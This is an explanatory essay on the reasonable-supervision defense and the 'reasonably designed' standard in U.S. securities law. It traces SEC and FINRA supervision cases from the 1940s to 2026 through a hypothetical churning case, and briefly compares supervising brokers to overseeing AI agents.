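# The Reasonable-Supervision Defense and the "Reasonably Designed" Standard in U.S. Securities Law

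## Who must supervise whom in a brokerage firm?

The reasonable-supervision defense protects a brokerage firm, or a manager inside one, against a charge of failing to prevent someone else's violation, if the firm had sensible procedures for catching violations and the accused carried them out. Congress added it to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 in 1964, as part of Section 15(b)(4)(E). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and the industry's own regulatory body have written many rules that require firms to keep procedures "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. Under both the defense and these rules, a supervisor must take sensible precautions but need not guarantee that nobody will break the law.

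### The firm, its people and its regulators

A broker buys and sells securities for customers, and a dealer buys and sells them for its own account. Many firms do both, so lawyers use the term broker-dealer. Most broker-dealers are companies or partnerships. Section 15, codified in the U.S. Code as *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, requires a firm to register with the SEC and to join a registered securities association, or a stock exchange if it trades only there. For most firms that means joining the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which took over from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 2007. FINRA is a private organization whose rules bind its members by contract. The SEC oversees it and hears appeals from its discipline. In one appeal, the SEC reviewed FINRA's findings that a representative had churned customers' accounts and that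 the firm's president had failed to set up a reasonable supervisory system.

A representative holds a license to sell securities and deals with customers. A branch manager runs the office where the representative works. Senior managers at head office decide what the firm sells, whom it hires and how it pays them. Compliance staff, also usually at head office, draft procedures, report on unusual trading and advise everyone else on the rules. They often have no power to give a representative orders, which matters when regulators ask who was a supervisor.

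FINRA's *3110. Supervision* sets most of the requirements for who supervises whom. A firm must assign every representative to a named supervisor with suitable qualifications. It must also place at least one principal (someone who holds a supervisory license) in each office that does sensitive work, such as approving new accounts or holding customers' money. Supervisors may not supervise their own activities, report to anyone they supervise, or have their pay decided by someone they supervise. A very small firm may depart from these restrictions if it documents why it has no choice. The firm keeps final responsibility for supervision even when it delegates the work.

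The firm must set all this out in its written supervisory procedures, which state who reviews what, how, how often, and what evidence of the review the firm keeps. FINRA requires the procedures to list supervisors' titles, locations and responsibilities, and to have a principal review all the firm's securities transactions and document that review in writing. The firm may concentrate its detailed reviews on the riskiest transactions. It must amend the procedures promptly when the law or its own arrangements change. When something goes wrong, the procedures are among the first documents an investigator will want, because they record what each person had agreed to do.

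### Answering for an employee and answering for oneself

Under vicarious liability, or respondeat superior, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing without having done anything wrong itself. If a delivery driver runs someone over on the job, the injured person can sue the delivery company, even if it trained its drivers very well. A failure-to-supervise charge instead holds supervisors responsible for their own failure to take steps that might have stopped someone else's wrongdoing.

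Judge-made common law readily held employers vicariously liable but seldom punished a failure to supervise. *Someone Should Have Done Something!*, Catalano's article from the standpoint of a lawyer who heads a broker-dealer practice, traces this to the distinction judges drew between harming someone and failing to help. A manager who skipped a review of a salesperson's trades only withheld a benefit from the customer. Unless a statute or contract required the review, the customer had no claim against the manager, though the manager might have to answer to the employer, who had paid for the review. A worker who failed to stop a colleague's illegal act was not ordinarily responsible for it either.

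The employer's vicarious liability also did not pass down to the manager. The California Supreme Court held in *Malloy v. Fong* (1951) that respondeat superior does not apply between a supervisor and subordinates, because a supervisor's economic and legal position is quite different from an employer's. According to Catalano, the policies behind the employer's liability are to encourage employers to monitor their employees and to shift the loss to the business. But vicarious liability creates no separate duty to monitor, and the employer owes the same damages no matter how much or how little it did to prevent the harm.

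This is a somewhat stark statement of the common law, because many state courts also recognize a claim for negligent supervision. That claim is mainly available against employers, and it usually requires that the employer knew or should have known that a particular employee was dangerous. It is much narrower than a general duty on managers to maintain a system for catching misconduct.

Under Section 20(a) of the Exchange Act, anyone who controls a violator shares the violator's liability unless the controlling person acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Catalano likens this to respondeat superior, though some courts have required firms to show a working system of supervision before accepting their good faith. Section 15(b)(4)(E) makes failure to supervise a ground for discipline in its own right. The SEC can use it against a firm or an individual who "failed reasonably to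 supervise" someone under their supervision who broke the securities laws.

### A retired customer's account

The rest of this discussion uses a hypothetical case. A retired customer, aged 76, has an account worth $440,000 at a mid-sized broker-dealer. Over twelve months, her representative recommends many purchases and sales, and she agrees to each because she trusts him. The purchases total $4.8 million, and commissions and other trading costs total $100,000. The investments gain $20,000 before costs, so she ends the year with $360,000, a loss of $80,000.

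Regulators look at two ratios in a case like this. The turnover rate is the year's purchases divided by the average value of the account:

$$\text{turnover} = \frac{\$4{,}800{,}000}{\$400{,}000} = 12$$

The representative has in effect replaced the whole portfolio once a month. The cost-to-equity ratio divides the year's trading costs by the same average value:

$$\text{cost-to-equity} = \frac{\$100{,}000}{\$400{,}000} = 25\%$$

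Her investments had to earn 25 percent in the year before she made a cent.

The representative's branch manager supervises 20 representatives, who together place about 300 trades a day. At one minute per trade, reviewing them all would take five hours. The firm's written supervisory procedures, which compliance staff drafted and senior management approved, require the manager to sign the daily list of trades and review a monthly exception report, an automatically generated list of accounts with unusually high costs. The retired customer's account appears on ten of these reports. The manager signs every daily list but never opens the exception reports or telephones the customer. The procedures set no deadline for reviewing the reports, and nobody at head office is responsible for checking whether he reads them.

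The figures in real cases can be much higher. *FINRA Charges Firm and CEO for Facilitating Excessive Trading* (Lofchie) describes a FINRA complaint over 2,217 trades in 17 months, about six every trading day, in two accounts of an 89-year-old retired customer. FINRA alleged trading costs above $2.9 million, close to 35 percent of the firm's commission revenue for the period. If these allegations are right, it is hard to see how anyone at the firm who looked at its revenue could have missed the accounts.

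### Who could face charges, and for what

The representative faces the most serious accusation. The SEC treats churning, which is trading a customer's account heavily to earn commissions, as fraud under Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 and Section 10(b) of the Exchange Act. Fraud requires proof of a guilty state of mind. A representative who was only careless or mistaken about his strategy may still have broken Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule that requires him to act in a retail customer's best interest when he recommends a trade. Either breach can serve as the underlying violation that the SEC needs for a case against anyone else under Section 15(b)(4)(E).

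The SEC can discipline a broker-dealer because a person associated with it willfully broke the securities laws, a power that Catalano again compares to respondeat superior. It can also charge the firm with its own failure to supervise. The sanctions range from censure, a formal reprimand, to revoking the firm's registration. FINRA can bring its own case over the firm's supervisory system under Rule 3110. The customer can try to recover her losses from the firm as the representative's employer.

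The common law would mostly have left the branch manager alone, but under Section 15(b)(6)(A) the SEC can charge individuals with failure to supervise and impose penalties up to a bar from the industry. FINRA also pursues managers. In April 2026 it suspended a former branch manager at Spartan Capital for failing to supervise trading in 114 accounts. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Branch Manager Suspended at Firm Accused of Widespread Churning* (2026), those accounts bore nearly $10 million in trading costs and lost nearly $8 million. Lofchie, in *FINRA Suspends Branch Manager for Failure to Stop Excessive Trading*, adds that senior customers held 53 of the accounts and that FINRA found the firm had built its business around the misconduct. The case is therefore an imperfect match for the invented manager, who overlooked one bad account in an otherwise ordinary office.

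Head office may be held responsible for the firm's supervisory procedures and for any supervision it did not delegate. In June 2026 FINRA faulted Reid & Rudiger and its chief executive for lacking a system reasonably designed to detect churning, and faulted the firm and two supervisors for ignoring red flags (signs of misconduct that a reasonable supervisor would follow up). Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports that cost-to-equity ratios at the firm reached 111 percent and that the supervisors had not used the exception reports available to them. An executive can also be held responsible because the firm's own system refers problems to him. At the brokerage J.P. Turner, an account that traded heavily enough triggered a "Level 4" alert, which the executive vice president had to review. SEC Actions' *SEC Brings Proceedings Involving Failure to Supervise and Churning* describes the SEC's allegation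 that two representatives' accounts reached that level a total of seven times and that he never did more than restrict commissions. An SEC judge found that he had failed reasonably to supervise, and he did not appeal that finding.

Compliance staff who drafted the procedures can face a supervision charge if they were supervisors, but the SEC has never clearly defined who is one. Kelley Drye's *Doing the Right Thing Finally Pays Off for General Counsel of Broker-Dealer* describes the best-known dispute, in which the SEC's enforcement staff alleged in 2009 that Urban, a firm's top lawyer, had been the supervisor of a representative accused of violations. The judge's broad view of who counts as a supervisor alarmed legal and compliance professionals. The commissioners then split evenly and dismissed the case, which left the judge's decision without effect and the question unresolved.

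InvestmentNews' *Alexander Capital, censured by SEC, will pay $411,000 for failure to supervise* (2018) reports that the SEC charged three brokers with fraud and two of their managers with failing to supervise them. The SEC also censured Alexander Capital, which agreed in a settlement to give up $193,775 in alleged gains, plus interest, and to pay a $193,775 penalty.

### Hearings and settled orders

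The SEC can bring a supervision charge in an administrative proceeding, which takes place inside the agency rather than in court. The commissioners open the case with an order that sets out the allegations. An administrative law judge, whom the SEC describes as an independent adjudicator, then holds a public hearing without a jury, rules on the evidence and writes an initial decision, which the commissioners may review.

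In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC cannot impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because the accused has a right to a jury. The Court did not confine its reasoning to fraud, and several appeals courts have since asked whether the claim before them has roots in the common law (Congressional Research Service, *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy*, 2026). On that test, the SEC may be able to defend in-house fines for poor supervision more easily than in-house fines for fraud if Catalano is right that the common law hardly recognized a duty to supervise, though the negligent-supervision cases point the other way. Non-monetary sanctions look safer for now, since a federal judge has ruled that the SEC may still pursue industry bans in its own proceedings (Corso, *SEC Defeats Post-Jarkesy Challenge To Industry Bans*, 2026).

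Many cases settle before a hearing. The accused signs an offer of settlement, and if the commissioners accept it, they issue a settled order containing the agreed terms. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), the agency usually does not require admissions. From 1972 it required settling parties not to publicly deny the allegations, but it dropped that condition in May 2026 and will not enforce past promises not to deny.

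A settled order is therefore good evidence of what the SEC considers poor supervision, but weak evidence of what a judge would hold after hearing both sides. Firms study these orders anyway. In 2019, the SEC settled with an institution that had no clear instructions for investigating red flags. *A Failure to Supervise* (Nowak, Zaccaro and Solomon, 2019) turned that order into a checklist for a law firm's clients, which covered deciding when to investigate, naming who is responsible, and recording the scope and findings.

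### Why people who oversee AI agents take an interest

Securities regulators have dealt for decades with supervisors who, like the branch manager with his 300 trades a day, answer for more activity than they can watch. FINRA, for instance, presumes that a principal will be the on-site supervisor of only one supervisory office. A firm that wants the same principal to cover two or more must consider whether that person has "the capacity and time" to do it, and must document why the arrangement is reasonable. The same question arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input. A person may set a dozen of them to work at once and be unable to read all of their output in a working day.

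## Why did Congress create the defense?

Before 1964, the SEC could not have brought its own proceeding against the representative who churned the retired customer's account or the branch manager who never opened the exception reports. It could seek an injunction in federal court or refer the case to prosecutors, but its administrative powers covered only registered firms. Over about twenty years, it stretched those powers to punish supervisors indirectly, on a legal theory that might not have survived a serious challenge. In 1964, Congress let the SEC charge individuals directly and added the defense to define the limits of a supervisor's responsibility.

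### The SEC's powers before 1964

Under the old Section 15(b), the SEC could revoke a firm's registration if anyone the firm controlled had willfully broken the securities laws. Revocation put the firm out of business, even if it was large and few of its people had done anything wrong. The SEC could not suspend a registration for a few weeks, but it could suspend the firm from the NASD or a stock exchange for up to twelve months, or expel it. Even a short suspension from the NASD hurt, because its members could not deal with non-members. The court in *Peoples Securities Company v. Securities and Exchange Commission* considered NASD membership necessary for profitable business in underwriting and in trading outside the exchanges. Owens (1965), speaking as an SEC commissioner in *The Securities Acts Amendments and the Broker-Dealer Community*, described the old choice as "either slapping an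 offender on the wrist or lopping off his head".

The SEC could not discipline employees directly, but it could make it hard for them to find work at other firms. Without the SEC's approval, the NASD could not keep a member firm that employed someone who had been "a cause" of an order against a firm. The SEC could therefore punish a firm and name an employee as a cause, which gave other firms a strong reason not to hire him. In 1955, for example, it revoked the registrations of a partnership and a corporation and found that Rupert H. Johnson was a cause of the revocation, an order he challenged in *Johnson Company v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Catalano objects that the idea of a "cause" had no limits and that the people named as causes had no procedural rights of their own.

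### Supervision as a reason for leniency

In *Bond & Goodwin* (1944), a salesman was buying bonds for a corporate customer. He misled the bonds' owners into selling, then confirmed the trades as though his own firm had been the buyer, which hid the profits. The firm argued that nobody else there had known, but it was held responsible for his fraud because it controlled him. Its precautions were mostly to hire intelligent, experienced men and rely on their judgment.

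The commissioners found that supervision of the salesman "was slight, if it existed at all". They did not accept the officers' ignorance as an excuse for the firm, because the officers were ignorant only because they had not supervised him. But they did not say that the firm had broken the law by failing to supervise. They called supervision a matter of "business prudence" and considered it only in deciding how severe the penalty should be. Because only one of the firm's many salesmen had done wrong and the firm had since tightened its controls, they suspended it from the NASD for 30 days and left its registration intact.

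*E. H. Rollins & Sons* (1945) involved a much bigger firm, with five main offices and 24 smaller ones. The manager of its St. Louis office overcharged customers (mainly three charitable funds), churned their accounts, and made fictitious or unauthorized trades. He also paid secret rebates to his brother, a fund trustee. He kept 45 percent of the profit on the business he brought in. The regional manager in Chicago, who was supposed to supervise him, received 25 percent and had approved or set the prices of bonds sold to the funds.

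The firm argued that the trouble was confined to one small office and that revocation would injure many innocent people. The commissioners replied that senior officers of a large organization cannot know the details of every transaction, so its controls must be adequate. They added that those in authority must show "the utmost vigilance whenever even a remote indication of possible irregularity" reaches them. Later commissioners quoted this standard as if it were a legal duty, but in 1945 it only explained why the firm could not expect leniency.

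The St. Louis manager was himself a registered broker-dealer, so the SEC could revoke his registration. It had no such power over the regional manager. The commissioners instead found grounds to revoke the firm's registration, suggested that this "might well be avoided" if both men left, and reserved their decision until the firm confirmed that they had gone. They also suspended the firm from the NASD for 60 days. In effect, the SEC removed a supervisor it could not charge by threatening his employer. The evidence against this supervisor was good, and the commissioners thought he knew enough about the trading to count as a participant.

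### Failure to supervise becomes taking part

The brokerage business grew quickly after the Second World War. Many inexperienced investors entered the market, and firms opened branches far from head office and staffed them with new salesmen. By 1960, the SEC's annual report listed the supervision of broker-dealer firms among the agency's current problems (SEC, 1960).

*Reynolds & Co.*, decided that year, covered misconduct in five branch offices between 1953 and 1959. In Carmel, California, a salesman with discretion over customers' accounts traded them heavily. The office manager and the partner in charge of the west coast offices learned of the high volume in two accounts and raised it with him, but accepted his answer that volume did not matter while the accounts were making money. After the firm banned discretionary accounts, the partner noticed that the heavy trading had continued and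 told the manager to check with the customers. The partner relied on the manager to do this, but the manager asked only the salesman, who lied, and took his word.

In Chicago, another salesman traded without authority for more than a year. His superiors investigated him for forging customers' signatures but let him keep working as usual, and he then changed a customer's address to his own. In Berkeley, an assistant manager and others promoted uranium stocks while he sold his own shares. In Minneapolis, a salesman stole money by requesting checks payable to customers and forging their endorsements.

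The commissioners declared that they had "repeatedly held" that brokers and dealers have a duty to supervise, but the decisions they cited had mostly treated supervision as prudence or as a requirement of NASD rules. They then went further, saying that when fraud resulted from a failure to maintain a proper system of supervision, that failure "constitutes participation in such misconduct". This made supervisors who had committed no fraud willful violators for the purpose of sanctions. The SEC suspended the firm from the NASD for 30 days and found that the responsible partners and managers were causes of the suspension. They could keep working in the industry, but they risked further proceedings if they worked as supervisors or administrators.

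A court had already accepted part of this reasoning in 1952, when the federal appeals court in New York upheld a finding that a firm's dominant partner had caused its expulsion from the NASD by failing to set up a supervisory system. The judges rejected his argument that an omission could not logically cause someone else's violation. But in that case an NASD rule had required the system, and the partner had complete control of the firm. *Reynolds* extended the idea to branch managers and treated their omissions as fraud under federal law. In *The Duty to Supervise*, Longstreth (1982), then an SEC commissioner, expressed some doubt that the SEC would have won a contested case on this theory. The SEC did not have to litigate it in *Reynolds* because everyone involved settled.

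The SEC applied the theory twice more in 1963, in cases against Sutro Bros. & Co. that also rested on agreements with the accused. The supervisors were far less implicated this time. In one case, over credit, nearly two dozen salesmen in four branches helped customers exceed the legal limits on credit for buying securities by borrowing from an outside lender. The New York Stock Exchange warned the firm, which banned the practice in May 1960 and closed the lender's account. The salesmen continued the practice through other brokers and banks, and a branch manager on Long Island helped hide it. There was no evidence that the managing partner had arranged any of the loans.

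But he had no procedure for checking whether people obeyed the ban. The lender's owners still visited the firm's offices and left their forms there, and staff who came across borrowers' accounts did not report them. The commissioners said the firm needed "more specific and self-executing procedures". The defense would soon require something close to this, a system for detecting violations as well as a rule against them.

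In the other case, a representative in the firm's Washington office worked secretly with a company's controlling shareholder to sell unregistered stock. The office manager read the offering circular, saw confirmation from the company's lawyer, and approved sales to other dealers only. The commissioners accepted that he was not part of the scheme and was entitled, to some extent, to trust his subordinates. They still found that he should have looked harder, because the block of stock was suspiciously large and the circular and the company's filing were inconsistent. The circular implied that the company could not operate unless it sold every share, but the filing implied that it had not sold them all. They treated him too as a "participant" in the violations. The SEC suspended the firm for 15 days in each case, with the suspensions running concurrently, and the finding did not stop the manager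 from staying at the firm.

The penalties were light, but by 1963 a manager who had made honest inquiries could still be found to have willfully participated in a securities violation. No statute or rule specified how much inquiry would have been enough.

### What the Special Study found in large firms

Congress had meanwhile commissioned a broad study of the securities markets from the SEC, which published it as the *Report of Special Study of Securities Markets* (1963). Its chapter on selling, *Broker-Dealers, Investment Advisers and Their Customers* (1963), examined several large firms in detail.

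Merrill Lynch is the most useful example because it took supervision seriously. Donald Regan, one of its vice presidents, testified in the *Special Study Hearing* (1962) that the firm had 150 offices and 8,700 staff, of whom more than 500 worked in management and supervision. It had three checks on what its salesmen sold. Branch managers reviewed every transaction daily, head office received a daily computer transcript of transactions in all branches, and the traders who executed orders could refuse certain speculative stocks.

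None of the three checks caught the Aquafilter sales, and management learned of the problem from an SEC inquiry in August 1961. That April, a salesman from Merrill Lynch's Pasadena office went to a cocktail party given by Aquafilter's president, returned to his desk at about six in the evening and started telephoning customers. Two colleagues overheard him and joined in. By the end of the next day, the office had sold more than 20,000 shares. Across the firm, salesmen sold almost 100,000 shares in 14 weeks, without asking the research department for an analysis and in breach of several of the firm's rules. The stock reached about $8.50 during Aquafilter's promotional campaign but was bid at five cents by September 1962.

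Regan blamed illness among the people who should have noticed, and above all the volume of trading that spring. The firm had handled $2.4 billion of over-the-counter securities in the year, of which Aquafilter accounted for only several hundred thousand dollars. Those figures give the excuse some force, but the study's staff thought that any one of the three checks would have caught the sales early if it had been working properly. Merrill Lynch offered to cover its customers' losses and disciplined eight salesmen.

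At Shearson, Hammill & Co. the staff found "a total breakdown in supervision". The New York partners had refused to underwrite shares in USAMCO, a new vending-machine company, because the issue was too speculative. But the partner in charge of the California branches was one of USAMCO's first directors, and he directed where most of the 290,000 shares offered went. He and other Shearson partners and salesmen received about 36,800, and 78 Shearson customers received 136,000. The shares sold at $1, rose to nearly $20 and fell to a bid of five cents within a year of the offering. The head office had a sensible policy against underwriting such issues, but it did not forbid its own people to trade the stock, and the partner who supervised the branches was promoting it.

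These were bad cases from a time of heavy speculation and may not be typical, but the study's general findings were also unfavorable. According to Catalano's summary, staff found overtrading even at firms that had procedures to detect it, and most firms gave little attention to whether a recommendation suited the customer. Most charges under the NASD's supervision rule concerned failures to initial transactions or check correspondence. The NASD had no way to judge whether a member's system worked. A manager who signed every daily list, like the one in the invented example, would probably have satisfied the NASD.

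The study recommended that each firm make one senior executive responsible for supervision, that managers of large branches sell less and supervise more, and that large firms use computers to detect overtrading. The staff wrote that "no system of supervision can be expected to be totally effective", given all the improper ways of selling securities. They asked firms, at a minimum, to aim their supervision at the common abuses, which were overtrading, misrepresentation and unsuitable recommendations.

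Longstreth notes that the study also recommended giving the SEC the power to proceed against individuals without naming their firm. The SEC's existing sanctions were so severe that it often could not justify using them over isolated misconduct at a well-run firm. The NASD had a similar difficulty. When a firm reported its own salesman for misconduct, the NASD would charge the firm with poor supervision to gain jurisdiction over him, and then generally dismiss that charge.

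### What Congress changed in 1964

The Securities Acts Amendments of 1964 dealt with the all-or-nothing problem by adding lesser penalties. The SEC could now censure a firm or suspend its registration for up to twelve months. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, it could also act directly against individuals by censuring them, suspending them or barring them from working for any broker-dealer. The Senate committee wrote that acting only through the firm was "awkward and may be unfair" to innocent colleagues, and that some violators had gone unpunished as a result.

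Congress also listed new grounds for discipline, including willfully helping someone else's violation and failing reasonably to supervise a person who committed one. Because failure to supervise was now a separate ground, the SEC no longer had to treat a careless manager as a participant in a fraud.

But the new power exposed many more people to discipline, and the old cases gave them little idea of what they had to do, so Congress added the defense. A person would not be treated as having failed reasonably to supervise if two conditions were met. First, there had to be procedures, and a system for applying them, that "would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect" the violation as far as practicable. Second, the person had to have reasonably carried out his own duties under those procedures, without reasonable cause to believe that others were not following them.

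The Senate Report illustrates this with a branch manager who sets up appropriate procedures for his office, carries out his own responsibilities, and has no reason to believe that anyone is disregarding the procedures. If an employee breaks the law anyway, the manager is not responsible. Nor are partners at head office responsible for a violation in a branch if they have done their own jobs and the branch has suitable procedures. The managing partners must, however, make sure that the firm establishes and follows such procedures.

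The invented branch manager would lose, because the procedures required him to read the exception reports and he did not. The Sutro managing partner would probably lose too, since he had a prohibition but no system for enforcing it. The Washington office manager would have a better argument than he had in 1963, though the warning signs he missed would still count against him.

Owens explained the defense's purpose to Chicago bond dealers eight months after the law passed. He said that by writing a specific exception into the statute, Congress had "to say the very least, encouraged" firms to establish and enforce comprehensive procedures. The SEC could not find a failure to supervise if the procedures could reasonably be expected to detect and prevent violations and the firm and its supervisors carried them out properly. He also made clear that a firm with inadequate or unenforced procedures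 could expect discipline. The NASD revised its own rule soon after the amendments, and from 1965 it required members to have written supervisory procedures.

The defense did not fully protect firms. The Senate committee stated that the new ground for discipline, failure to supervise, would not reduce the SEC's existing power to discipline a firm for a violation by anyone associated with it. A firm with excellent procedures could therefore defeat the supervision charge and still be liable for a salesman's fraud. Some members of Congress worried instead that the SEC would now discipline salesmen and leave their employers alone. William Cary, the SEC's chairman, assured them that it would act against both in nearly all cases. The SEC later used its discretion in favor of careful firms. Longstreth said in 1982 that it generally did not charge a firm that had supervised properly and was not involved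 in the violation, because such a firm might itself be a victim. This practice helps careful firms, but it depends on the SEC's restraint, whereas an individual supervisor can rely on the statute.

Longstreth and Catalano disagree about how much of the old case law Congress meant to keep. Longstreth thought the amendments codified the duty to supervise that the SEC had developed in its enforcement cases. Catalano reads them as creating no duty and only penalizing failure in duties that come from elsewhere, mainly NASD rules and the firm's own procedures. He argues that the SEC soon abandoned this scheme. The legislative history seems to favor Longstreth on firms. Cary told Congress that the bill "expressly codifies the Commission view" that failure to supervise is a basis for proceeding against a firm, and the Senate committee described the duty as one the SEC had long recognized. Catalano's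 reading is stronger for individuals, because the text of the defense and the branch-manager illustration both tie a supervisor's responsibility to his duties under the firm's procedures.

### Investment advisers

In 1975 Congress extended the failure-to-supervise ground and the defense to investment advisers, who are paid to advise clients on securities. It put both in Section 203(e) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In *Investment Adviser Regulation*, Owens (1972) had called the field "a subject too long neglected."

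Advisers had fewer rules to guide them in using the defense. The NASD and the exchanges spelled out what supervision involved for broker-dealers, but the Special Study had pointed out that no self-regulatory body could write ethical codes for advisers. The SEC did not adopt a general rule requiring registered advisers to have written compliance procedures until 2003. For nearly three decades, advisers who wanted the protection of the defense had to work out largely for themselves what reasonable procedures would contain.

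## What does the defense require, and what does it not cover?

Section 15(b)(4)(E) contains both the supervision charge and the defense to it. Congress has not changed the defense's wording since 1964, but it has lengthened the list of laws whose violation can lead to a charge. The defense matters only if the SEC's enforcement staff, who act as prosecutors in its hearings, can first establish the charge.

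### What the enforcement staff must prove

An administrative law judge set out the elements of a failure-to-supervise case in the SEC's *In the Matter of Dean Witter Reynolds Inc* (2001). Someone associated with the firm must have violated the securities laws, and the accused must have had supervisory authority over that person and failed reasonably to supervise them. The judge required the SEC staff to prove its case by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely true than not.

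The underlying violation must breach the federal securities statutes, the Commodity Exchange Act, the rules made under any of them, or the rules of the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, which governs dealers in state and local government bonds. Breaking a FINRA rule or a state law is not enough. Even a manager who neglects supervision for years cannot face this charge unless a representative commits one of these violations.

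Proving the underlying violation can take much of the effort in a failure-to-supervise case. The Dean Witter case concerned a representative in Hayward, California, who handled the accounts of several elderly women, one of whom had lent him $90,000 without interest. He was not a respondent, but the staff still had to prove that he had churned the accounts, which meant showing that the trading was excessive for the customers' goals, that he controlled it, and that he intended to defraud them or recklessly disregarded their interests. Control was hard to prove because the women had not authorized him to trade without asking. The judge inferred control from their age, their lack of investment experience and their personal ties to him.

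The retired customer in the invented case, who agrees to every trade because she trusts her representative, is in much the same position. A customer who argued about each recommendation and turned some down might not be. If she were not, and the representative had broken no other federal rule, the branch manager would not be liable under Section 15(b)(4)(E), however badly he had supervised.

The violator must also have been "subject to his supervision", a phrase Congress did not define. The judge treated the violator's association with the firm as a separate element, but Catalano reads the statute more broadly. On his reading, the statute's phrase "another person" could include someone outside the firm, such as a smaller broker whose trades the firm processes. The text seems to support him. The statutory definition of "person" covers human beings, companies and governments, but does not mention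 software such as an AI agent.

The SEC presumes that anyone in the direct chain of command above the violator is a supervisor, as Schapiro (1993) explained in a speech while she was a commissioner. Lawyers, compliance officers and other specialists are harder to classify. In *Tennenbaum* (1982), the SEC disciplined a Bear Stearns partner for failing to supervise a salesman whom the firm's procedures had not assigned to him. The partner alone could let salesmen trade options at their own discretion, and the commissioners thought that giving this permission made him responsible for seeing that the salesman did not abuse it.

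In *Huff* (1991), Schapiro and another commissioner proposed a narrower test, under which a person was a supervisor if it should have been clear to him that he was responsible for someone else's actions and could do something effective about them. In its 1992 report on Salomon Brothers, where a trader had submitted false bids in Treasury auctions, the SEC asked whether a person had the "responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct" of the employee. It concluded that the firm's chief legal officer had become a supervisor once senior executives brought him in to help deal with the false bids.

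Catalano dislikes this line of cases. Tennenbaum had warned his firm's management that supervision in the salesman's office was weak, and the SEC used that knowledge against him. So an employee who reports a gap in supervision may become responsible for fixing it. The tied vote in the Urban case, which Kelley Drye describes, left the limits of the term "supervisor" unsettled.

The last element is that the accused "failed reasonably to supervise, with a view to preventing violations". Carelessness is enough, because Congress did not require supervisors to act "willfully", as it did in the other half of the same subparagraph for people who help someone else break the law. In an example from LexBlog, an employee of the brokerage AOC supplied inflated price quotes on mortgage-backed securities in return for business. The SEC did not need to show that the firm or its chief executive knew about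 the scheme, because they had not set up procedures reasonably designed to prevent and detect it.

The staff may not need to show that better supervision would have stopped the violation. In *Paine, Webber, Jackson & Curtis* (1969), a hearing examiner recommended dropping the case against a firm and its office manager, partly because nobody had proved that the manager's negligence made a difference. The commissioners disagreed and censured both. They thought it was enough that the supervisory failures had occurred in "the very area in which violations occurred".

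Even when the facts are against the accused, the SEC must also find that a sanction is in the public interest, and it must generally bring the case within five years. The Dean Witter judge declined to base a finding on older conduct but considered it as background.

### The two halves of the defense

Clause (i) requires both procedures and a system for applying them. A written ban is not enough if nobody checks compliance, as at Sutro in 1960.

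The phrase "would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect" refers to what a sensible person would have predicted beforehand. Schapiro made a similar point about individuals, saying the question was whether they responded reasonably to what they knew at the time, not whether another course would have worked better in hindsight. "Insofar as practicable" allows for cost and scale. Catalano would go further and generally accept management's judgment of what was practicable, provided it acted rationally and in good faith. The commissioners showed less deference in 1969, when they found "important gaps" in procedures that their own examiner had considered acceptable.

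Clause (i) also refers to "any such violation", so the test concerns the kind of misconduct that took place. A firm with superb controls against insider trading cannot rely on them in a churning case. The Dean Witter judge quoted an earlier decision in which the SEC refused to give a manager a "hypothetical passing grade" for his supervision as a whole.

Under clause (ii), the accused must have reasonably carried out his own duties, without reasonable cause to believe that others were ignoring the procedures. Read literally, the second condition concerns only suspicions that people are not following the procedures, not suspicions of fraud. A manager might follow the procedures exactly, know that his colleagues do too, and still be suspicious of one representative. The SEC is unlikely to excuse him for doing nothing, since he has arguably not carried out his duties "reasonably", and in 1969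 it was still quoting its old demand for "utmost vigilance".

Catalano thinks clause (i) relates to the firm, because only the firm has a duty to maintain procedures, and clause (ii) relates mostly to the individuals who carry them out. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the clauses are joined by "and", so anyone claiming the defense must satisfy both. A branch manager can lose it because head office wrote poor procedures, and a firm can lose it because it had reason to know that a manager was skipping his reviews. The 1963 Senate Report also made the managing partners responsible for seeing that procedures existed, so clause (i) can matter to senior individuals personally.

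Under the opening words of Section 15(b)(4), the SEC can also sanction a firm if the firm or "any person associated with" it did one of the listed things, and failing reasonably to supervise is on the list. On a literal reading, a firm with excellent procedures must answer for a branch manager who disregarded them. Catalano acknowledges that the firm was liable for its associates' lapses, but argues that it should answer for a supervisor only if it had reason to know of the problem.

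The SEC judge's decision in Dean Witter fits that more lenient view. He held that the firm had satisfied the defense even though one of the Hayward branch managers had already settled a charge of failing to supervise the same representative. The settlement does not prove that the manager failed. Under the firm's procedures, the compliance department looked for unusual accounts and sent inquiries to the branch manager, who investigated and reported back. The judge thought it reasonable for the firm to rely on its managers, partly because they were experienced and licensed, and "most importantly" because they could be personally liable.

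Such wins seem to be rare. Catalano, relying on a book from 2000, writes that the SEC has never dismissed a failure-to-supervise claim against a broker-dealer. This seems inconsistent with Dean Witter unless he means decisions by the commissioners themselves.

### Burden of proof, and whether the defense adds anything

The statute does not specify who must prove that the defense applies. The Dean Witter judge required the staff to prove that supervision was unreasonable. The judge also called the defense a "safe harbor" but did not clearly say who must prove it. Schapiro called it an "affirmative defense", which normally means the accused must prove it.

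Both approaches appeared in a case the SEC opened in 2014 against Charles Yancey of Penson Financial Services. The SEC's enforcement staff argued that he could not "take shelter" in the "affirmative defense". *Respondent Charles W. Yancey's Responsive Post-Hearing Brief* focused on the charge, arguing that the staff had not met its burden because he had properly delegated supervision of the employee in question. The SEC judge found that Yancey had not failed reasonably to supervise either of the two employees at issue.

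The burden of proof matters most when records are missing. Suppose a manager testifies that he read every exception report but kept no notes, and the judge finds the evidence evenly balanced. If the staff must prove that he did not read them, the staff loses. If the manager must prove that he did, he loses the defense, but the staff still has to prove the charge. The burden on the defense therefore matters only if the defense can clear someone the staff could otherwise prove liable.

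In *Paine Webber*, the commissioners seem to have thought that it could not. They said that the section "requires reasonable supervision" and treated the two clauses as a description of how to meet that requirement. A comment on a state securities act published by the Maine Legislature similarly says that "failed to supervise reasonably" includes not having reasonable procedures in place. On this reading, the defense only spells out what "reasonably" already means in the charge.

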